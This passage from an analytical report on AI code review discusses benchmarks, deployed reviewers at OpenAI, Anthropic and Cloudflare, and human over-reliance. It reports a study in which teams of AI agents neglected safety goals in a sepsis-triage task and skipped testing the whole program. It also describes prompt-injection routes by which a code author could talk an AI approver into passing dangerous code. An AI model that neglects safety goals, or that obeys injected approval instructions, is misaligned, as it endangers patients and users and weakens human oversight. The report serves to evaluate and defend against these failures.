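*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) instead counted an AI tool's suggestion as right if the author of the pull request changed the code in response. This method can score hundreds of thousands of reviews, but a lack of response is hard to interpret. In more than half of the pull requests, no person did anything visible after the AI review, so the researchers left those out. Developers can also ignore a correct warning because they have no time, or accept a pointless one because the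 change is quick to make.

The researchers therefore asked experts to judge 150 of the tools' comments without seeing how the developers had responded. The experts thought 61% of them identified a real issue. This is probably the most useful single estimate of precision, although it averages over several tools. Tools whose comments developers acted on more often also tended to do better with the experts (rank correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools). Two of the researchers work for Greptile and Augment, which have their own review products.

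Precision looks much worse when a benchmark treats a fixed list of comments as the complete answer, because correct comments that aren't on the list count as wrong. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own tool with Claude Code on 1,505 reference comments. Its tool had a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max had a higher recall, 23–29%, but a precision of only 7–8%, though some of the comments counted as wrong may have been correct.

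Such lists are far from complete. Zhang and colleagues report that experts labelled the same 50 pull requests several times, and each new round found real issues that the previous one had missed. They also say that every company that publishes a benchmark of review tools comes first in it. The test in *OpenCodeReview* fits that pattern, and its comparison would be more convincing if someone else had run it.

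Lists made from human review comments have a further problem, since most of those comments aren't about bugs. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) found that eight models raised only 15–31% of the issues human reviewers had flagged, and concluded that AI review remains far below expert level. The test shows that models comment on different things from people, but it can't show who finds more bugs, because it gives models no credit for bugs the human reviewers missed.

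### Choosing between research proposals

Reviewers can usually settle a dispute about code by finding an input that makes the program fail, but they have no such test for a research plan until someone carries it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two proposals for empirical safety research they preferred, then asked models the same question. The researchers discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence in their judgments.

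The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, well below the 77% that Baig and colleagues estimate for another experienced researcher. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% roughly 95% of the time. The best result is therefore hard to distinguish from luck, especially since it is the highest of several.

Agreement with experts is also a weaker standard than a passing test. The experts would disagree with each other on almost one pair in four, even after discussion and with their less certain judgments removed. In the physics problems, an expert could redo a calculation and concede that the model was right, but no calculation shows who is mistaken when a model and an expert prefer different safety proposals. Carrying out both proposals and comparing the results would be a better test, but it would take far longer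 and cost far more.

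## Deployed reviewers: what companies report

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cloudflare run AI reviewers on their own code every day and have published figures from these reviews. The figures cover far more code changes than any controlled test, and the bugs in those changes are real. But nobody knows how many bugs the changes contained, so the companies measure other things, such as how often developers act on a reviewer's comment.

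### OpenAI's Codex reviewer

Suppose a programmer changes a function so that it returns nothing instead of an empty list when a search finds no results. The changed lines look harmless, but the program crashes in another file, where older code tries to loop over the result. Most early AI reviewers saw only the diff and perhaps a few lines around it, so they could only have guessed at this bug.

The reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025 can open any file in the codebase and run code, so it can find every place that calls a function and test one of them. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When OpenAI let it explore the codebase and run code, it caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms, presumably because it could test a suspicion before reporting it. Training a model specifically for code review helped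 further. When people rated comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects, the trained reviewer's were less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

A reviewer also has to decide which of its suspicions to report. OpenAI wants each reported finding to be worth more than it costs. If *p* is the chance that the finding is correct, *S* the time it saves, *V* the time needed to verify it and *F* the damage from a false alarm, the company's formula gives a value of $pS - V - (1-p)F$. This is positive when

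$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

With the invented numbers from the start of this report (an hour saved, ten minutes to verify, 15 minutes of damage), the reviewer should report anything that is more than 33% likely to be a bug. If the suspected bug could leak customer data and catching it would save 20 hours, the threshold drops to about 2%. For a typo in someone's private notebook, an example Trębacz and colleagues also use, a correct comment may save less time than it takes to read, so the reviewer shouldn't report it even when certain.

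So the formula by itself doesn't favour precision, because even an unlikely bug is worth reporting if it would be serious enough. OpenAI's reason for putting precision first is that developers abandon a noisy tool. That risk makes *F* much larger than the time wasted on one comment. If the trust lost with each false alarm is counted as two hours, the threshold for the ordinary bug rises from 33% to 72%. Nobody has measured this loss precisely, and OpenAI describes its setting as an "opinionated guess" that teams can change with their own instructions.

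The checker that scores Codex's work during training can be oversensitive, because no developer has to read its false alarms. It can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer of real pull requests often has to infer what the developer wanted. Trębacz and colleagues think using one checker for both jobs could harm both training and review. A generator that learned to score well with that checker might start writing overcautious or stylised code, which would be harder to review well. They therefore train the shipped reviewer as a separate task. The reviewer and the generator are still the same underlying model, so separate training doesn't make their errors independent.

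### How often developers act on Codex's comments

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself in OpenAI's cloud service. The author changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is about equally effective on both kinds of code, though they acknowledge that the two groups of pull requests differ. The seven-point gap could mean that the reviewer is slightly less accurate on Codex's code. Or developers may be quicker to abandon a poor pull request that took only a prompt to create, in which case a correct comment leads to no change.

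Comparing acceptance rates is a weak test of whether the model overlooks its own mistakes. If the reviewer misses a bug for the same reason the generator made it, it doesn't comment on that bug, and the acceptance rate of its other comments stays the same. It might be a warning sign if the reviewer commented on a smaller share of Codex-written pull requests than of other pull requests, but OpenAI published that share only for Codex-written code.

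OpenAI also tested how much computation checking takes. The researchers used serious bugs in OpenAI's own code that an earlier reviewing model had reported and people had confirmed. GPT-5.1-Codex then reviewed the same changes with different amounts of computation. It found a large share of the bugs with a small fraction of the computation the generator had used. More computation mostly reduced false alarms.

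This supports the idea that finding a fault takes less computation than writing faultless code, but the result was weaker for code that Codex had written. The reviewer found fewer of the known bugs in that code, and its recall fell faster as its computation budget shrank. This may be because the generator has already missed any bug that remains in its code, so a brief review by the same model is less likely to find it. The test probably overstates the reviewer's recall on both kinds of code, because the list of known bugs includes only those that an earlier AI reviewer had found. OpenAI also notes that when the reviewer used more computation and reported something new, the test couldn't establish whether it was right.

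By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day for outside users. Over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive, though people who ignore a comment usually don't react to it. OpenAI also says that fewer merged changes now need bug fixes, but it doesn't give a number. It warns teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

### Anthropic's bug hunters and voters

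Anthropic's reviewer, launched in March 2026, splits the work among several copies of Claude. According to the product's documentation, *Code Review*, each copy looks for a different class of problem in the diff and the surrounding code. A verification step then checks every suspected bug against what the code actually does. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them next to the relevant lines. It uses a separate label for bugs that predate the change.

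The team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has its verifying agents vote on each finding. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three verifiers accepts 90% of real findings and 30% of false ones, and a finding needs two votes to pass. If their errors are independent, the panel keeps 97% of the real findings and only 22% of the false ones. If the verifiers always make the same errors, three votes are no better than one. Either way, voting can only remove findings, so it can't recover a bug that none of the bug-hunting agents reported.

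The share of Anthropic's pull requests that got substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its AI reviewer. Code output per engineer had tripled within a year, and Anthropic says that many pull requests were getting a skim instead of a close read. The increase shows that the AI reviewer comments on many changes that would previously have received no substantive comments, but these figures don't measure how many of those comments prevented a failure.

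The size of the change made a big difference:

| Lines changed | Pull requests with findings | Average number of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 | 84% | 7.5 |

Small changes therefore had at least ten findings per thousand lines, compared with at most 7.5 in large changes. Large changes may contain more routine code, or the reviewer may miss more problems in them, even though it assigns them more agents.

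Some findings are bugs that a person would have had little reason to look for. While reviewing a change to the encryption code in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, Claude found an older bug in nearby code. A mismatch between two data types was silently wiping the stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised them.

Anthropic reports that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. That would mean a precision of over 99% only if engineers examined every finding and marked all the wrong ones. In the commercial version, each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers can ignore both. If developers rated only 5% of findings and marked one in six of those as wrong, only about 0.8% of all findings would be marked wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, experts thought that only 61% of AI tools' comments identified a real issue. Anthropic's reviewer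 may well be better than the average of those tools, but the two figures measure different things.

A review took about 20 minutes on average and usually cost $15 to $25. OpenAI's formula leaves out this cost. Reviews of small changes averaged half a finding each, so at $15 per review, each finding would cost $30. However, small changes get a lighter review, which probably costs less.

### How many people look at a change to Claude Code

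Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes what happens to a typical change. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the diff in a fresh session. The pull request then goes through automated tests, the review by hunters and voters, and a separate security review. An open finding from either review blocks the merge, although the commercial product doesn't block merging by default.

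An AI classifier next decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. Some parts of the code always need a person. The classifier's recall matters a lot because if it wrongly decides that a risky change needs no approval, no other person has to look at it. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version before the company gradually releases it. Developers can quickly switch off a feature that causes problems.

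The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without more reverts (undoing changes already merged) or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each change, how much they comment and how long the change waits for them. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share later reverted fell by more than 40%.

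Wang acknowledges that code review also spreads knowledge of the codebase, which is harder to do under this arrangement. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's statement that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code.

The process also put one pull request through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. A loop this long can happen even when the reviewer works properly, because each fix adds new lines that the reviewer may also object to. If only one review in ten ended without a new objection, the average change would need ten rounds, and about one in 200 would need more than fifty.

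In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Paddo's own system had no such limit, and one large pull request went through repeated reviews, each of which found more bugs in the refund handling. Many of these bugs were real, but the previous round's fixes may have introduced some of them. A cap saves money and limits this kind of damage, but it may miss real bugs that a fourth round could find.

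The Claude Code team also turns past incidents into tests for the reviewer. The team keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if it improves the reviewer's score on these tests. This is one of the better practices the three companies describe, because an incident is a bug that got past the existing checks. The tests also need plenty of harmless code changes, or a reviewer could improve its score by flagging more of everything.

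Checking a model's work can involve more than reading it. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, reports an internal test in which Claude produced structured files and a separate grader checked them against written criteria. This raised the success rate by up to 10 points, mostly on the hardest problems. Osmani also recommends *property tests*, in which a developer states a rule that must always hold, such as that decoding an encoded message returns the original. A testing tool then tries thousands of inputs, looking for one that breaks the rule. Because the tool chooses the inputs, it can catch cases that both the programmer and a test writer would overlook, although the developer can still choose the wrong rule.

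### From commenting to approving

In March, Anthropic said its reviewer wouldn't approve pull requests because that was still a decision for people. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced that Claude could now approve changes that a team's policy allows.

Claude Ship adds two agents to the reviewer. PR Steward fixes failing tests, resolves conflicts with other people's changes and responds to review comments. After each update, it explains what it changed and how to undo it. It can't approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals reads a policy file the team wrote and decides whether a change can go ahead or needs a person. The policy can make that decision depend on the reviewer's findings.

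The published example is a low-risk documentation fix. One page wrongly implied that a certain key would give access to usage data for two of Anthropic's subscription plans. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a product manager asked Claude whether anyone was fixing the page, and Claude opened a pull request. The AI reviewer found nothing serious, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals accepted the change, and it was merged that evening.

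Anthropic recommends that most customers first run Claude Approvals in observe-only mode. A team can then compare Claude's decisions with people's before relying on Claude. This would reveal changes that Claude approves and a person rejects, but a faulty change that both approve would count as a success.

With every part switched on, Claude can write, review, repair and approve the same change. Paddo's main objection to the Claude Code team's process is that all of its AI reviewers are Claude, so their votes aren't independent. Earlier experiments give this objection some support, but they also suggest that a checker's accuracy can matter more than its model family.

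Paddo went through about five weeks of logs from a setup in which OpenAI's Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews code after Claude has reviewed it. In 45 of 51 such reviews, the second model found at least one bug that Claude accepted as real when asked to check, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice if the payment service took too long to respond. Another let a user read other users' files by hiding slashes in a file path.

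These numbers are rough. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and 12 of the 29 reviews that found one were of the same pull request. Some of the bugs were in code that developers added after Claude's review. Claude also didn't review the code a second time for comparison. Another Claude run might have found some of the bugs too, since the same model can find different bugs on different runs, as Bens's test at Shopware showed. Paddo calls the numbers a signal and not a benchmark, which seems right. Claude judged about a quarter of the second models' findings to be wrong, so adding another company's model also adds work.

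### Cloudflare's seven specialists

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, first tried several existing AI review tools but found them too inflexible for a company of its size. It then gave a model the diff and asked for bugs. The model reported syntax errors that didn't exist and advised programmers to add error handling to functions that already had it. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system Cloudflare built instead. Up to seven AI reviewers each look for one kind of problem, such as security holes, slow code or outdated documentation. A coordinator then checks uncertain findings against the source code, removes duplicates, nitpicks and doubtful findings, and posts a single comment.

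Cloudflare put much of the work into telling its reviewers what to ignore. The security reviewer, for example, has instructions not to report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions, or problems in code that the change doesn't affect. The second rule would probably have excluded the bug that Claude found in TrueNAS. Cloudflare accepts missing some bugs like this so that engineers will be willing to read the comments.

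A change of ten lines or fewer goes only to the coordinator and one general reviewer, unless it touches security-related files. Larger changes get more specialists. The coordinator usually runs on one of the most expensive models (in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4), while cheaper models do most of the searching.

Unlike Anthropic's original product, this system can also approve or block changes. It approves a merge request (the equivalent of a pull request on GitLab, the code host Cloudflare uses) if it has only minor suggestions, or a warning that involves no risk to the live service. It withdraws its approval if several warnings together suggest a risk. It blocks the merge if it finds a single critical bug, meaning one that would cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit. An engineer can override these decisions by writing "break glass" in a comment.

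A system that can approve changes is also a target for manipulation. The author of a merge request could write text in its description that looks like part of the coordinator's instructions, for instance by closing one section of the prompt and opening a false one. Cloudflare removes the markers that would make this possible, but the models still read the author's text, so an author could try to persuade them in ordinary words to approve bad code. Protection against dishonest insiders is a main purpose of the four-eyes principle in banking.

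### What Cloudflare's numbers show

From 10 March to 9 April 2026, the system carried out 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and the average review cost $1.19. Each merge request was reviewed 2.7 times on average as engineers updated their code, which brought the cost to about $3.25 per merge request. In March, Anthropic quoted a much higher cost of $15 to $25 per review. Without results from both systems on the same set of bugs, we can't tell how much more the expensive review finds.

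The reviewers produced 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review. Cloudflare's breakdown for the four most productive reviewers is:

| Reviewer | Critical | Warning | Suggestion | Critical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 6,460 | 29,974 | 38,464 | 8.6% |
| Documentation | 155 | 9,438 | 16,839 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 65 | 5,032 | 9,518 | 0.4% |
| Security | 484 | 5,685 | 5,816 | 4.0% |

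In Cloudflare's counts, the code quality reviewer's share of critical findings is twice as high as the security reviewer's, although the company writes that the security reviewer has the highest share.

The seven reviewers together reported 7,425 critical findings, or one for every six or seven merge requests. This probably overstates how many separate changes could have taken down a service or let an attacker in. Some findings are probably repeats, since the system lists an unfixed problem again whenever it reviews a new version. Others may be false alarms or real bugs rated too severe. Cloudflare says the system flags real bugs with "impressive accuracy" but gives no precision figure.

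The company is proudest that engineers used the override only 288 times, on 0.6% of merge requests. That percentage is a poor estimate of how often the reviewer was wrong, because most merge requests had no block to override. A better measure is the share of blocked merge requests that were overridden. If the system had blocked 2,400, for example, 288 overrides would be 12% of them. Engineers also have easier ways to deal with a false alarm, such as replying that they won't fix it, after which the system treats the problem as resolved. But some overrides had nothing to do with false alarms, because the override is also meant for urgent repairs and AI provider outages.

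Cloudflare reports that its AI reviewers often don't know why engineers designed a system in a certain way. They can see that a change alters how other programs must communicate with a service, but can't confirm that all those programs have been updated. They also struggle with bugs that appear only when two processes run in a particular order. A reviewer needs knowledge from outside the diff to catch these kinds of bugs, and tests often miss them too.

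### What acceptance and revert rates leave out

None of the three companies reports its reviewer's recall in everyday work, meaning the share of all the bugs in the code that it finds. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments and 60 of them identify real bugs. Its recall is 75% if the code contained 80 bugs but 7.5% if it contained 800, and developers couldn't tell which from reading the comments. Pereira and colleagues found that most of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but that it missed 92% of the known bugs, a recall of 8%.

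A company could estimate the missing number by having two reviewers examine the same changes separately. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake: they catch and mark some, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If one reviewer finds $n_1$ bugs, the other finds $n_2$ and they share $m$, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one reviewer finds 40 bugs, the other finds 30, and 20 of those are the same, the estimated total is 60, of which the reviewers together found 50. But the formula assumes that the reviewers' findings are independent. Two models that notice the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones will have a large overlap, so the estimated total will be too low.

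Acceptance rates have a different problem, which is that they don't measure precision, the share of comments that are right. Suppose 60 of 100 comments are right, and developers change the code after 45 of those and after 8 of the 40 wrong ones. The acceptance rate is 53%. It is also 53% if only 40 comments are right and developers change the code after 38 of those and after 15 of the 60 wrong ones. OpenAI's figure for human-written code is compatible with a precision of either 60% or 40%.

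A developer may act on a wrong comment because the change is quick and harmless, or because arguing would take longer. In a small test by the AI company Imbue (2026), a reviewer raised issues with 8 of 15 tasks that a coding agent had already solved. Six comments asked for more tests and two concerned possible errors. Another model then acted on the comments. Most of the solutions still worked, but one broke because the fixing model changed more than the comment asked for. That comment would still count as a success in an acceptance rate. Imbue also found that longer comments, which included the reviewer's full reasoning, made it easier for the fixing model to change too much.

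Acceptance means even less when an AI decides which comments to accept. OpenAI says that developers often use Codex to respond to its reviewer. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a single command that has Claude open a pull request, review it and fix the problems it judges to be valid. If Claude accepts 90% of Claude's comments, that rate measures agreement between two copies of one model, which could agree on an invented bug as easily as on a real one. The rate also depends on the command's effort setting. At low effort, the reviewer shows only its highest-confidence findings, and at higher effort it adds less certain ones. A team could therefore raise its acceptance rate by choosing a lower setting, while catching fewer bugs.

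Revert rates are closer to what a team cares about, because a revert usually means something went wrong. But the Claude Code team's two figures don't show that it had fewer failures. If the number of merged changes doubles and the reverted share falls by 40%, the number of reverts rises by 20%. That may still be a good result for twice as much work, though users are affected by the number of failures rather than the share.

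The share can also fall without any change in the quality of review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team reverts 4% of risky changes and 0.5% of routine ones, and that agents mostly add routine ones:

| | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Risky changes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Routine changes | 1,000 | 3,200 |
| Reverted changes | 45 | 56 |
| Reverted share | 2.25% | 1.33% |

The number of merged changes has more than doubled and the reverted share has fallen by 41%, yet each kind of change fails at the same rate as before. The reverted share could also have fallen for other reasons. The models that write the code may have improved over the summer. A team that can switch off a faulty feature, or quickly merge a further fix, has less need to revert the original change. There had also been less time to find bugs in September's changes. Anthropic describes the review as one layer of a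 broader process, so even a real improvement wouldn't be due to the reviewer alone.

The companies also have reasons to choose flattering measures. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their reviewers. Cloudflare built its system for internal use, but the system runs partly on services that Cloudflare sells and promotes in the post. The companies' figures can't be used to rank the three systems because each company highlights a different measure: the share of comments that lead to a change, the share that engineers mark as incorrect, or the share of merge requests with an override. Zhang and colleagues' expert ratings of comments on public code are more useful for judging precision, even though two of the researchers worked for companies with their own review products.

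A randomised trial would provide much stronger evidence and should be practical for a company with enough code. The company could run the AI reviewer on every change but hide its comments on a random sample, while keeping the tests and human approval in place. It would then compare how many changes in each group caused problems over the following months. To protect users, it could still show comments about problems that looked dangerous, though the trial would then measure only the value of the remaining comments. If the reviewer reduced the share of faulty changes from 2% to 1.6%, the trial would need about 17,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Wang reports that in September, developers and agents were adding more than 30,000 changes a day to Anthropic's main codebase, so Anthropic could collect enough in little more than a day.

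## Surveys, team studies and rules: who stays responsible

A second checker adds its full value only if everyone else stays as careful as before. If the author expects the reviewer to find the mistakes, and the reviewer expects the tests to find them, a change can pass every check without anyone thinking hard about it.

### What developers report

In November 2026, LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, released a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations have clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and apply them consistently, and 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

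In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, so many of the 47% must also have people reading the code. But the reading is often partial, since 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI code reviewer, so it benefits from questions that show how overloaded human reviewers are. The 47% would be accurate to within about five points if the respondents were a random sample, but people who choose to answer a survey about AI code review probably aren't. I think the survey is decent evidence that AI agents often check their own work and that few organisations have settled rules for it. It can't show whether more bugs get through, and many of the respondents' organisations couldn't tell either,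 since only 22% of respondents said theirs track the defects that reach users.

A larger survey, which Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, drew on 2,590 developers at one multinational software company. Of those who answered the question, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse. But among developers who had reviewed code before AI wrote much of it, 47% said they now fall short of the thoroughness they want more often than they used to, compared with 19% who said less often. Both can be true if AI finds things that reviewers would have missed while the reviewers themselves read less. Developers who used AI for reviewing also didn't find it any easier to keep up with the volume of pull requests. (About 9% of the people invited took part, so this sample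 may be unrepresentative too.)

### What people do with an AI review in front of them

In the most direct experiment on over-reliance, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*) planted 48 faults in 12 short programs and had 29 developers review them. The developers started some reviews from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT (then based on GPT-4), and some from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted fault.

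ChatGPT's reviews named 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from those reviews ended up with a median of 50%, the same as developers who worked alone. If they had searched as well as the developers working alone, and had found faults independently of ChatGPT, the combined total would have been about 71%. That estimate is too high because some faults are hard for everyone to find, but the developers still seem to have added very little to ChatGPT's reviews.

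Developers given an AI review didn't hurry. The time spent was about the same in all three conditions, but they mostly looked where the AI had pointed. Those with ChatGPT's review commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for developers working alone. They reported more minor issues, but no more of the serious ones. In one program, ChatGPT had missed that a conversion to base 16 used base 8.

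The study is small, and according to its regression, the odds of finding a given fault with ChatGPT's review could have been anywhere from half to twice the odds without it. GPT-4 was also a weak reviewer by today's standards. If an AI reviewer finds most of the bugs, following it does less harm, but nobody then looks for the bugs it missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own. This takes almost no extra effort and keeps the two searches separate, but it gives up any time the AI might save.

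Evidence from everyday work covers far more reviews but is harder to interpret. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a human approved without comment stayed at around half.

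People at this company clearly did less reviewing per change, but the AI reviews may not be the reason, because each reviewer also had about twice as many pull requests. The share of changes later reverted did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But as He and colleagues point out, reverts miss many defects and are a poor guide to whether the code is getting harder to maintain.

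Reviewers may also get used to AI-written code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of each person's reviews to 37% in the second. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Yu and colleagues lean towards thinking that reviewers stopped looking closely, partly because the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. I find this unconvincing, because a reviewer who finds less wrong with the code will also approve more and comment less. The researchers did not measure the code's quality and acknowledge that the agents may have improved.

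But some results suggest that people don't leave the work to an AI reviewer. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after adopting GitHub Copilot's reviewer, maintainers of open-source projects reviewed about 10% more pull requests and wrote about 14% more comments on each. This extra activity doesn't necessarily mean they read the code more closely.

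### Agents that leave it to each other

AI agents can also rely on each other too much. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of AI agents behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, investigated why.

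In their main test, agents had to write a program that reads intensive-care patients' records and decides whom to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent split it into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

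With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

Reviewing didn't reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder its own reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also tried all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either. What helped most was naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, especially if the manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements. These are the average gains over an ordinary team across the five models:

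| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points (could be chance) |
| Safety document | 15 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points |
| Safety lead | 26 points |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points |

The safety lead alone was uneven, with weaker results for two of the five models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. After statistical adjustment for these three behaviours, single agents' advantage over teams shrank by 84%. This is a correlation, and it was much weaker in a second task,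 a news recommender that had to limit misinformation. The gap in that task was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models.

A program can catch more sepsis cases by treating more people, so the score measures which goal the agents favoured, not how many bugs they left in. The study therefore doesn't show that agents reviewing each other miss ordinary bugs. But it suggests that if every reviewer checks one part, a team should make someone responsible for testing the whole and give them the power to fix it. It also gives some reason to doubt that adding reviewers will make a team safer by itself.

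### One developer's log

The log that paddo published in October 2026 is best read as a case report. In it, a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 reviews that followed a review by Claude.

That is 57%, but this rate is a poor guide to what another team would find. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, so the 51 reviews are far from independent. The logs contain 597 second-model reviews, but paddo counted only the 51 that could be matched to an earlier review by Claude. Claude ran at medium effort and might have found more at a higher setting. A developer with simpler code or better tests might get a much lower rate from the same two models.

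The log shows that a second model can find serious bugs after Claude has reviewed a change. But in most of paddo's projects, paddo is the only person between the models and the users. A team with three colleagues reading each change would probably have caught some of these bugs anyway.

### Can an AI give the second approval?

A tool that only comments leaves the decision with a person, who may catch a bug the tool missed. If the tool can also approve changes, and the project requires only one approval, a change may be merged without any person approving it.

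GitHub has changed its position on this. In 2025, it promised in *Code review in the age of AI* that developers "will always own the merge button" and described the pull request as a guarantee that nothing ships until a person is willing to own it. On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* that Copilot's approval can count towards the number of approvals a project requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and Copilot's approval, like a person's, lapses if someone adds new code.

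If a developer asks Copilot to write a pull request, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval, and someone else must approve. This is a sensible version of the four-eyes principle, since the developer who requested the change is close to being its author. But where administrators allow it, Copilot's reviewer can now give a required approval. GitHub doesn't say in its announcement whether Copilot's reviewer may approve code that Copilot wrote. A team that wants to keep a person involved could require two approvals instead of one, or count AI and human approvals separately. According to paddo, Anthropic's Claude Code team never counts an agent's approval as a person's.

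An AI approver's instructions also need protection from whoever wrote the code. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot reviews a pull request using the review instructions in the author's version of the code. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but it could also let an author introduce a dangerous pattern and, in the same pull request, add an instruction saying the pattern is intentional. Administrators can reduce this risk by not letting Copilot approve changes to the instruction files, but only if they think to do so. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* reads its policy from the main version of the code and applies the strictest rule that fits, so a pull request can't loosen the policy used to review it.

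Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben* ("Copilot can now approve pull requests"), thinks GitHub designed the feature better than the headline suggests, but advises developers to talk to someone outside their team before turning it on. That's good advice for a company with auditors, because external rules vary. Newman and colleagues report that guidelines from OWASP, which publishes security advice for programmers, and from Debian, a version of Linux, require human review of every pull request. PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle card payments, accepts automated code review but also requires "authorized parties" to approve changes to live systems. An auditor would probably expect those parties to be people.

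LeadDev asked survey respondents who is accountable if one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. Since respondents disagreed, a company that lets models approve changes should decide who is accountable before something breaks.

### A law that requires two people

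Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act contains a four-eyes rule that only humans can satisfy. It covers remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Users of such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule doesn't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). EU or national lawmakers can also waive the requirement for a second person in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. These are some of the main uses of the technology.

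Article 14(5) isn't about code review, but it specifies what GitHub's approval count leaves open. It requires two competent people to check separately. Even so, both start from the match the system proposed. The reviewers in Tufano and colleagues' study also started from a machine's suggestions, and tended to stay with them. Two people who check a face separately could therefore still make the same mistake, because both have already seen the system's proposed match.

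### Should people stop approving low-risk changes?

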